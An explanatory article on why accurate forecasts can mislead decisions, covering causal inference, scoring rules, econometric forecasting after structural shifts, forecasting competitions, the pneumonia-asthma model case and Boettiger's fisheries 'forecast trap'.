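# Prediction and causal understanding in forecasting: why accurate forecasts can be poor guides to action

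## What is the difference between forecasting an event and explaining it?

A barometer measures air pressure. When its needle drops, a storm is more likely, and sailors have long used this pattern to plan. But falling pressure both moves the needle and brings the storm, so pushing the needle back up would not prevent the storm.

A *forecast* states what will happen if things take their expected course, usually as a probability or a number. A causal account describes how the outcome comes about and what would change if someone acted. A barometer reading is enough to forecast the weather, but it doesn't provide a causal account. Researchers in statistics, medicine, economics and philosophy have written about what goes wrong when people treat a good forecast as a causal account. The same concern applies to prediction markets, where traders bet on events and the price serves as the forecast.

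### Three questions about one outcome

In *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2019) sorts questions into three levels. The lowest level is association, which concerns what we can infer about Y from observing X. For example, a shopper who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. Statisticians write the probability of Y among cases where X is observed as P(Y | X). Ordinary forecasts belong to this level.

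The next level up is *intervention*, an action that sets X from outside. The probability of Y under such an action is written P(Y | do(X)). For example, a shop might want to know what will happen to sales if it doubles its price. Past sales figures alone are not enough to answer this, because earlier price rises happened under market conditions that may not hold for the new one. The top level is *counterfactuals*, questions about what would have happened if a past event had been different, such as whether a headache would have stopped without the aspirin.

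A model that can answer counterfactual questions can also answer questions at the lower levels of Pearl's hierarchy, but the reverse is not generally true. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* formalizes this in the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, which shows that data from one level almost always leave the answers at higher levels undetermined. Collecting more observations does not help determine those answers, though adding assumptions about causes sometimes does.

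Interventions and counterfactuals are easily confused. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, use a coin flip to distinguish them. Someone offers you $10,000 for calling the flip correctly, and you call heads and lose. The interventional effect of calling heads rather than tails is zero, since either call has the same chance of winning. But given that the coin came up tails, calling tails would have won you $10,000. A person deciding what to do next needs the interventional answer, while a court asking whether an injury would have happened but for the defendant's conduct needs the counterfactual one.

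A second notation, potential outcomes, makes the difficulty plain. Each person has an outcome Y(1) if treated and an outcome Y(0) if untreated, and the *causal effect* for that person is Y(1) − Y(0). Only one of the two outcomes ever happens, which statisticians call the fundamental problem of causal inference. They usually get around it by averaging. The average causal effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], compares a population in which everyone gets the treatment with the same population in which no one does.

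### A worked example: nurse visits

A hypothetical hospital discharges 1,000 patients, half of them severe cases. Nurses visit some patients at home, giving priority to the sickest. Some patients later return to hospital.

| Group | Patients | Return to hospital | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, visited | 400 | 180 | 45% |
| Severe, not visited | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Mild, visited | 100 | 10 | 10% |
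| Mild, not visited | 400 | 80 | 20% |

If we ignore severity and add up the rows, 190 of the 500 patients who had a visit return to hospital (38%), compared with 140 of the 500 who had none (28%). On these totals the visits look harmful, although the visited patients do better in both severity groups. Severity is a *confounder*, a common cause of the action and the outcome, because it makes both a nurse's visit and a return to hospital more likely.

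If the hospital sends a nurse to everyone, 225 of the 500 severe patients and 50 of the 500 mild ones return, or 27.5% overall. If it sends nurses to no one, 300 severe patients and 100 mild ones return, or 40%. The average causal effect of a visit is therefore a fall of 12.5 percentage points in the return rate, whereas the raw comparison showed a rise of 10.

Both calculations use the same rates within each group and differ only in the weights. Visited patients are 80% severe, so the observed rate is 0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 10% = 38%. The whole population is 50% severe, so the rate under universal visits is 0.5 × 45% + 0.5 × 10% = 27.5%. With z for severity, Pearl gives the general rule as

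P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, z) P(z)

where a plain forecast would have P(z | X) in place of P(z).

The rule assumes that severity is the only common cause of visits and returns. If the nurses also favoured patients who live alone, and living alone raises the risk of return, the 27.5% is wrong. Pearl points out that for three variables linked in this way, the data can't be used to test the assumption. Support for it has to come from elsewhere, such as knowing how the nurses chose patients. Alternatively, the hospital can avoid the problem by assigning visits at random.

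The rule also requires the rates within each group to stay the same when the hospital changes its policy. Wang and colleagues call this autonomy and warn that real systems do not always have it. If the same number of nurses made twice as many visits, each visit might be shorter, and the 45% and 10% rates would then no longer hold.

Even if both assumptions hold, we cannot answer the counterfactual question of whether a severe patient who had a visit and did not return stayed out of hospital because of it. Out of 100 severe patients, 60 would return without visits and 45 with them. Visits might prevent 15 returns and cause none, in which case 15 of the 55 patients who stay out, or 27%, do so because of the visit. Or visits might prevent 55 returns and cause 40, in which case all 55 stay out because of the visit. A randomised trial of any size could not distinguish these two possibilities,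 because both produce the same return rates and a trial never shows both outcomes for one patient.

### Calibration, discrimination and proper scores

A forecaster who gives every patient with a visit a 38% chance of return, and every patient without one a 28% chance, would have perfect *calibration*, meaning that the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. But anyone who used those two numbers to decide on visits would cancel the visits, and the return rate would rise to 40%.

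A forecaster can achieve calibration just by quoting the overall rate of 33% for every patient. Such forecasts lack *discrimination*, the ability to rank patients who return above patients who do not. The usual measure of discrimination is AUC, the chance that a randomly picked patient who returns had a higher forecast than a randomly picked patient who does not, with ties counting half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

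A *proper scoring rule* rewards both qualities. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) defines it as a rule under which the expected loss is lowest when the forecast equals the true probability, so a forecaster gains nothing by reporting a probability higher or lower than they believe. The best-known is the Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not) and averages the result over all cases. A lower score is better.

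*Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) credits Allan Murphy with the standard way of splitting this score, published in 1973. One part measures miscalibration, another (called resolution) measures how far the forecasts separate cases with different frequencies, and the remainder is the uncertainty in the outcome itself. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) shows why resolution matters by comparing two calibrated classifiers. One has no resolution, while the other predicts 80% half the time and 20% the other half, which makes it far more informative.

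Four forecasters at the invented hospital, all perfectly calibrated, would score as follows.

| What the forecaster uses | Probabilities quoted | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rate only | 33% | 0.50 | 0.221 |
| Visits | 38%, 28% | 0.56 | 0.219 |
| Severity | 48%, 18% | 0.67 | 0.199 |
| Severity and visits | 60%, 45%, 20%, 10% | 0.69 | 0.196 |

The forecaster who uses severity alone does almost as well as the one who uses everything, but leaves out visits, the only thing the hospital can change. Adding visits improves the Brier score by only 0.003, even though visits reduce the return rate by 12.5 percentage points. The scores are correct, but they compare forecasts with what happened while the nurses followed their usual habits, and a decision about visits would change those habits.

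How accurate a forecast looks also depends on the measure. Hofman, Sharma and Watts (2017), in *Prediction and explanation in social systems*, used one model and one month of data to predict how widely Twitter posts would spread. A researcher who computed AUC on a subset of the posts could have called the predictions extremely accurate, while one who computed the share of variance explained on the full set would have reported that 60% of the variance remained unexplained.

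### The thesis that explanation and prediction share a form

In the middle of the twentieth century, the leading philosophical account held that forecasting an event and explaining it were the same operation carried out at different times. In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) treated explaining an event as deducing it from general laws and statements of particular conditions.

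"Studies in the Logic of Explanation" (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) opens with a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water, where the mercury dips before it rises. The glass warms and expands first, which makes room for the mercury to sink. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands more than glass does. Deriving the dip from these premises explains it if the dip has already been seen, and predicts it if the premises are stated beforehand. Hempel and Oppenheim called this difference "of a pragmatic character" and accepted that an explanation is not fully adequate unless it could have served as a prediction. By this standard, explaining a car crash by a burst tyre is incomplete, because plenty of tyres burst without a crash.

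Hempel and Oppenheim valued explanation because general laws let people anticipate events and, to some extent, control them. In the thermometer case, the same laws help with both, which makes the thesis appealing. The thesis runs into problems when knowledge that lets people anticipate an event doesn't also help them control it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* sets out the standard counterexamples to the idea that deducing an event from laws is enough to explain it. One can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, the angle of the sun and the laws of optics, and this seems to explain the shadow. One can equally well deduce the pole's height from the shadow's length, the same angle and the same laws, but nobody thinks the shadow explains the pole's height. Similarly, one can deduce a storm from a barometer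 reading and a reliable regularity, but the reading is not part of why the storm occurs. The philosopher Wesley Salmon added the example of a man who takes birth control pills. One can soundly deduce that he won't get pregnant, since no man who takes them does, but the pills are irrelevant to why he doesn't.

These cases show that a good prediction need not be an explanation. Philosophers disagree more about whether a good explanation must also have been usable as a prediction, and Salmon thought it need not. Suppose that only a fifth of patients with a treatable strep infection recover quickly on penicillin. Salmon held that when one of them does, the drug and the type of infection explain the quick recovery, even though it was unlikely. One could object that these facts explain only the probability of recovery, not the individual recovery, but no similar objection is available in the flagpole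 case.

Salmon argued that explanations cite causes, and that a flagpole's shadow cannot explain its height because the shadow does not cause the height. Defenders of the deductive model replied, reasonably, that this helps little until someone says what a cause is. Salmon first tried to define causes using only statistical facts about which variables change the probability of which others. That attempt failed because different causal structures can produce the same statistical pattern. If air pressure drives both a barometer's needle and a storm, the needle and the storm vary together, but not once pressure is held fixed. Exactly the same pattern would appear if the needle drove the pressure and the pressure drove the storm. Ruling out the second possibility takes background knowledge or an experiment in which someone moves the needle and checks whether the pressure changes.

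### Explanation as an account of what would change

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023), the philosopher James Woodward holds that C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or the probability of E. The intervention must be free of confounding and must affect E only through C. A randomised experiment is the model case. On this account, explaining an outcome means answering questions about what would have happened if things had been different.

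Coulomb's law explains the strength of the electric field around a long, straight, charged wire because the same law gives the field for a different charge, or for a wire bent into a loop. The wire's colour is not part of the explanation, since repainting the wire would not change the field. The old counterexamples fail the same test. Moving a barometer's needle does not affect the storm, lengthening a flagpole's shadow with a lamp does not make the pole taller, and a man taking birth control pills would not become pregnant if he stopped.

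Explanatory claims of this sort hold over a limited range of changes. A spring pulls back in proportion to its stretch until someone stretches it so far that it breaks, while Newton's law of gravitation holds under a much wider variety of changes. Woodward calls this stability under change "invariance". A hospital that has measured the effect of one visit a week can't be sure that the same relationship holds for five.

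It is also possible to know a causal effect without knowing its *mechanism*, the chain of causes that produces the outcome. A randomised trial can establish that a drug produces recovery without showing how. Some philosophers of biology, including Carl Craver, consider an explanation deficient if it omits such detail, while critics answer that omitting detail sometimes improves an explanation. At the invented hospital, the 12.5-point effect is enough to compare visiting everyone with visiting no one. The managers could not use it to judge whether a phone call could replace the visit, because that depends on what the nurses do during the visit.

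### A four-way scheme for research

Jake Hofman and colleagues observed that people use "understanding" to mean both the feeling of having made sense of something and success in predicting it, and that neither implies the other. Hofman, Duncan Watts and several co-authors returned to the problem in a 2021 *Nature* article, "Integrating explanation and prediction in computational social science". The article classifies research along two dimensions, explanation or prediction and observation or intervention, according to a summary by Penn's Computational Social Science Lab, which Watts directs. The blog post *two cultures* (2024) lists the names of the four resulting categories, and the nurse visits can supply an example of each.

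| | Observing things as they are | Intervening, or facing changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| **Interest in particular factors and effects** | *Descriptive*: do visited patients return more often? (38% against 28%) | *Explanatory*: how much does a visit change the chance of return? (a fall of 12.5 points) |
| **Interest in outcomes** | *Predictive*: which of next month's patients will return if the nurses carry on as now? | *Integrative*: how many will return if everyone gets a visit, or at a hospital that has never had visits? |

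This classification is finer than the statistician Galit Shmueli's earlier division between explanatory and predictive modelling, because it separates two tasks that are both called prediction. Predictive modelling is used for new cases from the same distribution as the old ones, while integrative modelling is used for situations that change, either by themselves or because someone changes them.

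The right-hand column combines two different demands, forecasting under new conditions and predicting the effect of an intervention. When someone carries a barometer up a mountain, the old thresholds for a storm stop working, even though nobody has moved the needle by hand. A forecaster can fix this by collecting new readings at the new altitude. But readings alone, however many and at whatever altitude, can't show how pushing the needle would affect the weather.

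The lab says integrative work is rare, and the article calls for more of it. The article suggests that researchers test models outside the domains the data came from, alternate between predictive and explanatory modelling, and label each result with the cell it belongs to.

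## How can a model with the wrong causes forecast better than one with the right causes?

A forecaster who knows what causes an outcome still has to estimate how strong each cause is, usually from limited data, and relies on conditions outside the model staying the same. If the estimates are poor or those conditions change, a model that omits a true cause, or contains no causes at all, can be more accurate than one with the right causes. More data improves the estimates but does little about changes outside the model.

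### The price of estimating a true effect

Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, splits the error of a forecast into three parts. Suppose a statistician fits a model f̂ to a sample and uses it to predict Y for a new case. The expected squared error is

E[(Y − f̂)²] = Var(Y) + bias² + Var(f̂)

The first term is noise, the error that would remain even with the right model and exact coefficients. Bias is the gap between the true expected value and the model's prediction averaged over all the samples the statistician might have drawn. The last term, estimation variance, measures how much the prediction would differ from sample to sample.

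Someone testing a causal theory wants as little bias as possible, because a biased model misrepresents the theory. A forecaster cares only about total error and will accept some bias if doing so reduces estimation variance by more.

The trade is easiest to see with a single cause. Let x average zero and have variance s², let its effect on Y be β, and let the noise ε have variance σ²:

Y = βx + ε

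The right model includes x and estimates β from n observations. The wrong model leaves x out and always predicts zero, so it misses by βx, and its average squared miss is β²s². It estimates nothing, so it has no estimation variance.

The right model has no bias, but its estimate of β has variance σ²/(ns²). A prediction multiplies that estimate by x, so its variance is x²σ²/(ns²), which averages σ²/n because x² averages s². Leaving out the true cause therefore pays when

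β²s² < σ²/n

With β = 1, s² = 1 and σ² = 100, the two models compare as follows.

| Observations | Added by omitting the cause | Added by estimating it | Total error, wrong model | Total error, right model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2 | 101 | 102 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 101 | 101 |
| 200 | 1 | 0.5 | 101 | 100.5 |

With 50 observations, the wrong model's total error is only 1% lower, because most of the error is noise that neither model can remove. The advantage grows with the number of weak causes. Leaving out twenty unrelated causes of this size would add 20 to the error, while estimating them all would add at least 40.

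Shmueli lists the conditions under which omitting a predictor helps in a linear model with several predictors: very noisy data, a weak effect, a small sample or a narrow range of the omitted variable, and high correlation among the predictors. All but the last follow from the inequality above. Correlation helps because a predictor kept in the model can stand in for the one dropped. If the correlation between them is r, the error from omission falls to β²s²(1 − r²). With r = 0.9 it falls from 1 to 0.19, and the wrong model forecasts better until the sample reaches about 526 observations.

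That substitution is harmless for forecasting but not for deciding what to do. If the omitted variable causes both the remaining predictor and Y, it is a confounder. If the remaining predictor has the same variance as the omitted one but no effect on Y, its fitted coefficient will still be about 0.9. A reader who took that coefficient for a causal effect would wrongly expect raising the predictor by one unit to raise Y by 0.9.

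The same arithmetic applies to nurse visits in the invented hospital. Adding visits to severity improved the Brier score by about 0.003 for a forecaster who already knew the true rates. A forecaster who has to estimate the rates from past records needs four of them when visits are included, instead of two. With fewer than about 130 patients on record, the extra estimation error outweighs the gain, so the forecaster should expect a better score without the visits.

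### When the average moves

Economists encountered the second problem long before Michael Clements and David Hendry developed a theory of it in the late 1990s. Hendry (2005), in *Unpredictability and the Foundations of Economic Forecasting*, describes a long record of econometric models failing and of "naive devices" beating them. These devices simply extend the series, for example by forecasting that the next value will equal the last one. The record is surprising because econometric models contain information about causes that naive devices lack.

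The theory starts from a stationary world, where means and variances stay constant over time. Hendry and Mizon, in *Reformulating Empirical Macro-econometric Modelling*, list what economists can prove about it. Causal variables forecast better than non-causal ones. A model that makes full use of the available information, and explains the past at least as well as its rivals, also forecasts at least as well. Sudden breakdowns in accuracy are rare, even for models with the wrong variables, because the future looks like the sample. Castle and Hendry, in *Seeing into the Future*, add that estimation error does not greatly increase forecast errors here. That result fits the 1% margin in the single-cause example, but not a model with many weak causes and few observations.

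These results can fail after a *location shift*, a sudden change in the average level around which a series moves. Suppose that

y = 4 + 3x + ε

where the noise has variance 1 and x stays at 2, so that y averages 10. Then something outside the model raises the constant from 4 to 8, and y averages 14. The known cause x has not moved, and its effect is still 3 per unit.

The old causal model keeps forecasting 10. It misses by 4 plus the noise, so its mean squared error is 16 + 1 = 17 in every period until someone revises it. A forecaster who always predicts last period's value misses the change only in the period when it happens. After that, each error is the difference between two independent noise terms, so the mean squared error is 2.

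| Mean squared error | Before the jump | First period after | Each later period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old causal model | 1 | 17 | 17 |
| Same as last period | 2 | 18 | 2 |

In settled periods the naive forecast has an error of 2, compared with 1 for the causal model. After a jump of size d, the causal model's error is 1 + d², so the naive forecast does better if d is greater than 1, the standard deviation of the noise. Averaging the last four values would reduce the naive forecast's error to 1.25 in settled periods, but the average would take four periods to catch up with a jump. Castle and Hendry describe the same trade-off between smoothness and speed of adjustment.

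The naive forecast doesn't show how y would change if x rose from 2 to 3. The old causal model still gives the correct effect, a rise of 3 in y, even while its forecasts are off by 4.

A model can have the right causes and also forecast well. Economic forecasters often use an *intercept correction*, which adds the model's latest error to its next forecast. As long as x doesn't change, the corrected model gives exactly the same forecasts as "same as last period", so its mean squared error falls from 17 to 2. The correction doesn't change the coefficient of 3, so a model making the same causal claim can forecast very badly or fairly well, depending on an unrelated adjustment.

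The old model arguably did not have the right causes, since it lacked whatever raised the constant from 4 to 8. Hendry and Mizon acknowledge that the stationary-world results extend to a changing world if the model matches the process that generates the data. But they consider it impossible to build a model of an evolving economy that does so at every point in time. In practice, forecasters must choose between an incomplete causal model and a device that adapts quickly but includes no explanation of why the level changed.

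Many economic models assume that a series will return to its old average or path, so they are especially likely to forecast badly when that average or path changes. Castle and Hendry show successive forecasts of US output, each extending eight quarters ahead, around the recession that began in 2007. The forecasts repeatedly predicted a rise back towards the earlier path while output fell. They call this a hedgehog graph because the forecasts stick out from the actual series like spines.

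### A change in the effect that forecasts do not reveal

Hendry and Mizon also work out what happens when the effect of x changes along with the constant. Suppose the relationship moves from y = α + βx to y = α* + β*x, and x averages μ. The old model's forecasts are then wrong on average by

(α* − α) + (β* − β)μ

The old model's average forecast error is zero whenever the changes in the intercept and slope cancel out at the average value of x. For example, suppose x varies around an average of 2 and the relationship changes from y = 4 + 3x to y = 12 − x. The average of y is 10 both before and after, so the old model's forecasts are still right on average. But raising x by 1 now lowers y by 1, whereas it used to raise y by 3.

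The forecasts do become less precise. Their error variance rises by (β* − β)² times the variance of x, which here is 16 times the variance of x. If that variance is only 0.02, the error variance rises from 1 to 1.32, and it could take a long run of data to notice. Hendry and Mizon report that standard statistical tests have little power to detect changes of this kind, while shifts in the average are easy to detect. Forecast errors therefore reveal shifts in the average, which may leave the causal effect unchanged, but can fail to reveal changes in the effect itself.

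### Two cases from the British economy

One of the clearest real examples concerns narrow money, roughly cash and current accounts. People hold less of it when holding it means giving up more interest. Economists measured the interest forgone by the rate on competing deposits, which was about 12% in the mid-1980s. After the Banking Act of 1984, current accounts went from paying no interest to paying close to the competing rate within about six quarters. People now gave up very little interest by keeping money in them, and large sums flowed in.

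According to Hendry and Mizon, models that still used the competing rate alone forecast badly for years. Models that used the difference between the two rates kept forecasting well once the change was visible, and their estimated coefficients were the same before and after it. Simple extrapolation also avoided the prolonged failure. The causal theory, that people respond to the interest they forgo, was right, and the first models failed because they measured that interest wrongly.

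Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2024), in *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts*, fitted two models to monthly UK output for 2019 and 2020, a period that includes pandemic lockdowns. The first predicted each month's output from the previous month's and fitted the data very poorly. The second added seven adjustments for sudden changes during 2020 and fitted the data closely. But the first model's forecasts for January 2021 to June 2022 were far more accurate than the second's.

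Its success was partly a statistical accident. When a model leaves out large shifts, the estimated coefficient on last month's value tends to move towards 1, and with a coefficient of 1 the model forecasts something close to last month's value. The second model treated the lockdown changes as jumps in the level of output and ignored possible changes in how strongly one month's output depended on the last. The case shows that a model can describe the past well and still forecast poorly, but because neither model contained economic causes, it doesn't show whether causal knowledge improves forecasts.

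### Evidence from forecasting competitions

In forecasting competitions, entrants forecast the same series and the organisers compare the errors. The best known are the M competitions, which Spyros Makridakis began in the early 1980s. In the first two, exponential smoothing, which averages past values and gives recent ones more weight, beat the more sophisticated ARIMA models that many statisticians preferred. A simple procedure called Theta won the third competition, M3. The survey *Forecasting* (2020) describes it as a combination of linear regression and exponential smoothing.

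*Forecasting in social settings* (Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos, 2020) later compared leading methods from different competitions on the same data. On the 3,003 series from M3, the average percentage error was 16.6 for the plain naive forecast, 13.1 for Theta and 12.6 for a newer method that combines several standard forecasts, so the better methods improved modestly on simple extrapolation.

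Entrants in these contests used only the past values of each series, so the results compare simple extrapolation with elaborate extrapolation and provide little direct evidence about causal models. Hendry points to his earlier work with Clements suggesting that the simple methods did well because they adapt quickly to shifts, and that a complicated method with the same property might do just as well.

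*The tourism forecasting competition* (Athanasopoulos, Hyndman and colleagues, 2011) provides a more direct test. It compared extrapolation with models that included explanatory variables, using 366 monthly, 427 quarterly and 518 yearly series. The explanatory variables included relative prices in the tourists' home country and destination, which one would expect to influence where people travel. Extrapolation was more accurate, and on yearly data few methods beat the naive forecast.

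A model with explanatory variables needs future values of those variables. The tourism researchers tested their models both with the values that later occurred and with forecasts of those values. The models did better with the forecasts, even though the true values should have helped. Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos take this as a sign that the relationship between prices and tourism had changed during the study. Models whose coefficients could change over time did better than models with fixed coefficients, but worse than extrapolation.

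Other tourism studies rank the models differently, so the 2011 result is not a general rule, even for tourism. *Tourism forecasting accuracy of alternative econometric models* (2008) covers 25 destinations and finds that a model with drifting coefficients is best in the short term and the naive forecast is best up to two years ahead. This differs from the pattern Clements derives in *On winning forecasting competitions in economics*, where models without causes have the advantage at short horizons after a break. One possible reason is that drifting coefficients let an econometric model adapt, while its explanatory variables become harder to forecast further ahead. *Tourism demand forecasting in normal and crisis times* (2025) reports that a new averaging method, built on a model with explanatory variables, gave the best forecasts of monthly European tourism before and during the pandemic.

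The ranking changed more in the M5 competition in 2020. Entrants forecast 42,840 series of Walmart sales up to 28 days ahead, ranging from one product in one store to the total for ten stores (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020, *The M5 Accuracy competition*). They also had data on prices, promotions and special events. The winner, an undergraduate with little forecasting experience, averaged machine-learning models that each learned from many series at once. His error was 22.4% lower than the best standard benchmark's, which was a form of exponential smoothing. In M3 and M4, the winners had beaten the corresponding benchmarks by less than 10%.

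All five winning teams used explanatory variables, but these account for only part of their margin. In the organisers' tests of standard methods, adding information about promotions and events made exponential smoothing about 6% more accurate and ARIMA 13% more accurate. For exponential smoothing, the gain was 25.5% on total sales, 2.7% on a department's sales within a store, and roughly zero on individual products, where random variation dominates. The winners also benefited from learning across related series. Bojer and Meldgaard, in *Kaggle's Forecasting Competitions*, found a similar advantage in six other contests, where combinations of models trained across many series tended to beat methods that treat each series separately.

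Explanatory variables and machine learning did not guarantee a good result either. Only 415 teams in M5 beat all the benchmarks, and most teams had errors more than 13% higher than those of exponential smoothing.

Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos give two conditions that help explain why explanatory variables succeed in some fields and fail in others. Forecasters must be able to predict the variables accurately, and the variables' relationship to the outcome must last into the forecast period. Electricity demand meets both conditions. Weather services forecast temperature well a few days ahead, and people reliably turn on heating when it is cold and air conditioning when it is hot. Tourism met neither condition in the 2011 competition. Retail sales over 28 days seem closer to electricity demand, because a shop sets its own prices and promotions and knows the calendar in advance.

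Both conditions concern the stability of a pattern, and a pattern can be stable without being causal. If a retailer tends to run promotions in weeks when sales would have been high anyway, the difference in sales between weeks with and without promotions will be larger than the increase the promotions cause. The M5 winners could use that pattern to forecast sales without knowing how much a promotion adds.

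### What a forecasting record is evidence for

Accurate forecasts do not confirm a model's causal claims. A model with the wrong causes can forecast well because it leaves out effects that the sample is too small to estimate, because it adapts quickly after a shift, or because two changes in the relationship between its variables happen to offset each other. Shmueli's example is Ptolemaic astronomy, which sailors kept using for navigation long after astronomers had rejected its account of the heavens.

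The case of narrow money shows that forecast failure does not refute a causal claim either. Castle and Hendry conclude that after unpredictable location shifts there is "no necessary link" between how well a model forecasts and how close it is to the truth. Hendry and Mizon therefore advise against using forecast accuracy to choose a model for policy.

Forecasting records still give some evidence about causes. That evidence is weakest when averages shift and strongest when conditions are stable and data plentiful, since a model with the right causes should then forecast better. Shmueli also argues that prediction can help check theory. If a theory-based model forecasts far worse than the best purely predictive model, the theory is probably missing something, such as a variable or a more complicated relationship.

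Forecast errors can also help researchers find what went wrong. Errors of similar size in the same direction suggest a shift in level. Researchers can then look for its source, as they did with interest on current accounts, and re-estimate the model on data from after the change. If the coefficients are the same as before, the causal claim has survived a demanding test. If they differ, the relationship may have changed, possibly because people responded to a new policy, the problem raised in the economist Robert Lucas's critique.

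Researchers do not always collect the evidence needed for such checks. Shmueli and Otto Koppius searched 1,072 papers that two leading information-systems journals published between 1990 and 2006. They found 52 empirical papers that made predictive claims, and only seven of those had built or tested their predictions properly.

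## How can a more accurate model recommend a worse action?

Developers usually choose between models by testing them on past records, which show what happened under the treatments and policies of the time. The model that scores higher on such a test can give worse advice about a different treatment or policy, and the error exists before anyone acts on that advice.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the 1990s, a project at the University of Pittsburgh tried to cut the cost of treating pneumonia by finding patients who could safely stay at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 patients from 78 US hospitals. The researchers used 9,847 of the patients to build models that predicted death in hospital, and tested the models on the other 4,352. About 11% of the test patients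 died. Among the 30% or so with the lowest predicted risk, fewer than 1.5% died, whichever model the researchers used.

One of the methods produced readable if-then rules. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one of these rules assigned a lower risk of death to pneumonia patients with a history of asthma. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, so hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

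This explanation rests on clinical judgement. In a conference abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Rich Caruana recalls that the project's doctors thought that the pattern was "probably" real and that most asthmatic patients had probably gone into hospital immediately. In slides from 2017, Caruana adds that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner. Either explanation would make it dangerous to send someone home because of the rule.

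The models estimated P(death | asthma) under the care asthmatic patients usually received. A doctor deciding whether to send an asthmatic patient home needs P(death | asthma, do(home)). Suppose 5% of asthmatic patients die with intensive care and 25% would die at home. Records of a hundred times as many inpatients would bring the estimate closer to 5%, but they would contain no information about the 25% risk at home.

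Adding a column for intensive care to the records would help only if some asthmatic patients had not received it. Similarly, the adjustment used for the nurse visits would have failed if nurses had visited every severe patient, because the hospital would have had no return rate for severe patients without visits.

Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, who worked on the project, point out in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (1995) that a model built only from inpatients assumes that low-risk patients would do equally well at home. They planned to check this with data that included outpatients. Such data would help, but doctors choose whom to send home and may base that choice on signs missing from the records. Random assignment avoids this problem, and Cooper and colleagues preferred randomised trials for checking the predictions. For asthma, however,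 Caruana considers it unethical to collect the right data, because some patients would have to go without care that doctors believe they need.

The remaining option is to correct the model by hand. In a logistic regression, which gives each patient characteristic a weight, the researchers could change the weight on asthma from negative to zero or positive. This would probably make the model less accurate on the test patients, because they came from the same hospitals, where asthmatic patients received the same intensive care and mostly survived. A developer who chose the version with the better test score would therefore keep the dangerous, uncorrected model.

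The project decided against using neural networks, its most accurate models, which had an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers could have fixed the asthma problem in a neural network but had no easy way to find other patterns of the same kind. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a more readable type of model to the 14,199 records and found the asthma pattern again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death. The researchers suspected that earlier or more aggressive care explained these patterns too, but had not confirmed it.

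### The forecast trap

The pneumonia models had no variable for the choice between home and hospital. But even a model that includes the decision and correctly forecasts its consequences can recommend a poor choice. The ecologist Carl Boettiger demonstrates this with simulated fisheries in *The Forecast Trap* (2022).

The first simulation has five species: striped bass, cormorants and three kinds of herring that both eat. The manager counts bass and cormorants but not herring, and has to choose fixed levels of fishing for bass and herring at the start. The manager's objective gives half its weight to conserving cormorants, a quarter to the bass catch and a quarter to the herring catch.

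Model A treats the three herring species as one but keeps the links between predators and prey. Its estimates of herring growth are less accurate than its other estimates because nobody counts the herring. Model B also treats the herring as one species, but it misrepresents the link between bass and herring and oversimplifies the one between cormorants and herring. Boettiger calculated the best fishing levels under each model and applied them to the simulated ecosystem.

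Model A forecast the numbers of bass and cormorants accurately well into the future. Both populations declined, as forecast, and the manager using the model achieved only 38% of the utility attainable with full knowledge of the system. Model B forecast too many bass and too few cormorants, and the actual numbers were well outside its predicted range. Yet the fishing levels it recommended achieved almost the maximum utility.

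Model A accurately forecast the results of the policy that the manager followed. The manager chose that policy because model A forecast that no other would do better. But model B's fishing levels would have produced more than two and a half times the utility. So if model A was about right about its own policy, it must have greatly underestimated the results of model B's policy. The manager never tried model B's fishing levels, so this error never appeared in the forecasting record.

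### Where the error comes from

Boettiger's second simulation has one species of fish and is simple enough to work through. Each year the manager counts the stock and sets a catch, and the fish left in the water reproduce. The goal is the largest long-run catch, which means keeping the stock at about the size where it grows fastest. A 2021 draft of *The Forecast Trap* gives the equations. If Y is the stock left after fishing, its average growth over the next year is

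- Model 1: 2Y(1 − Y/16)
- Model 2: 0.5Y(1 − Y/10)
- True fishery: 0.002Y⁴(1 − Y/10)

The size of the stock also varies randomly by several percent a year. At three stock sizes, the equations give the following growth.

| Stock left after fishing | Model 1 | Model 2 | True fishery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.88 | 1.25 | 0.63 |
| 8 | 8.00 | 0.80 | 1.64 |
| 10 | 7.50 | 0 | 0 |

Model 2 is much closer to the truth at all three sizes. But growth in the true fishery is fastest at a stock of 8. Model 1 also peaks there, while model 2 peaks at 5. A manager who uses model 1 leaves about 8 in the water and can catch about 1.64 a year, while one who uses model 2 leaves about 5 and catches about 0.63.

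Boettiger compared the forecasts with a proper scoring rule, whose standard form is

S = −(x − μ)²/σ² − log σ²

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the forecast and x is the stock that the manager then observes. The first term penalises a miss, and does so more heavily when the forecast was meant to be precise. The second penalises vague forecasts. Higher scores are better here, unlike Brier scores. Over 100 runs of 100 years each, model 2 scored clearly higher, both without fishing and when the manager followed each model's advice. Overfitting can't explain this, because Boettiger scored the forecasts only on new observations.

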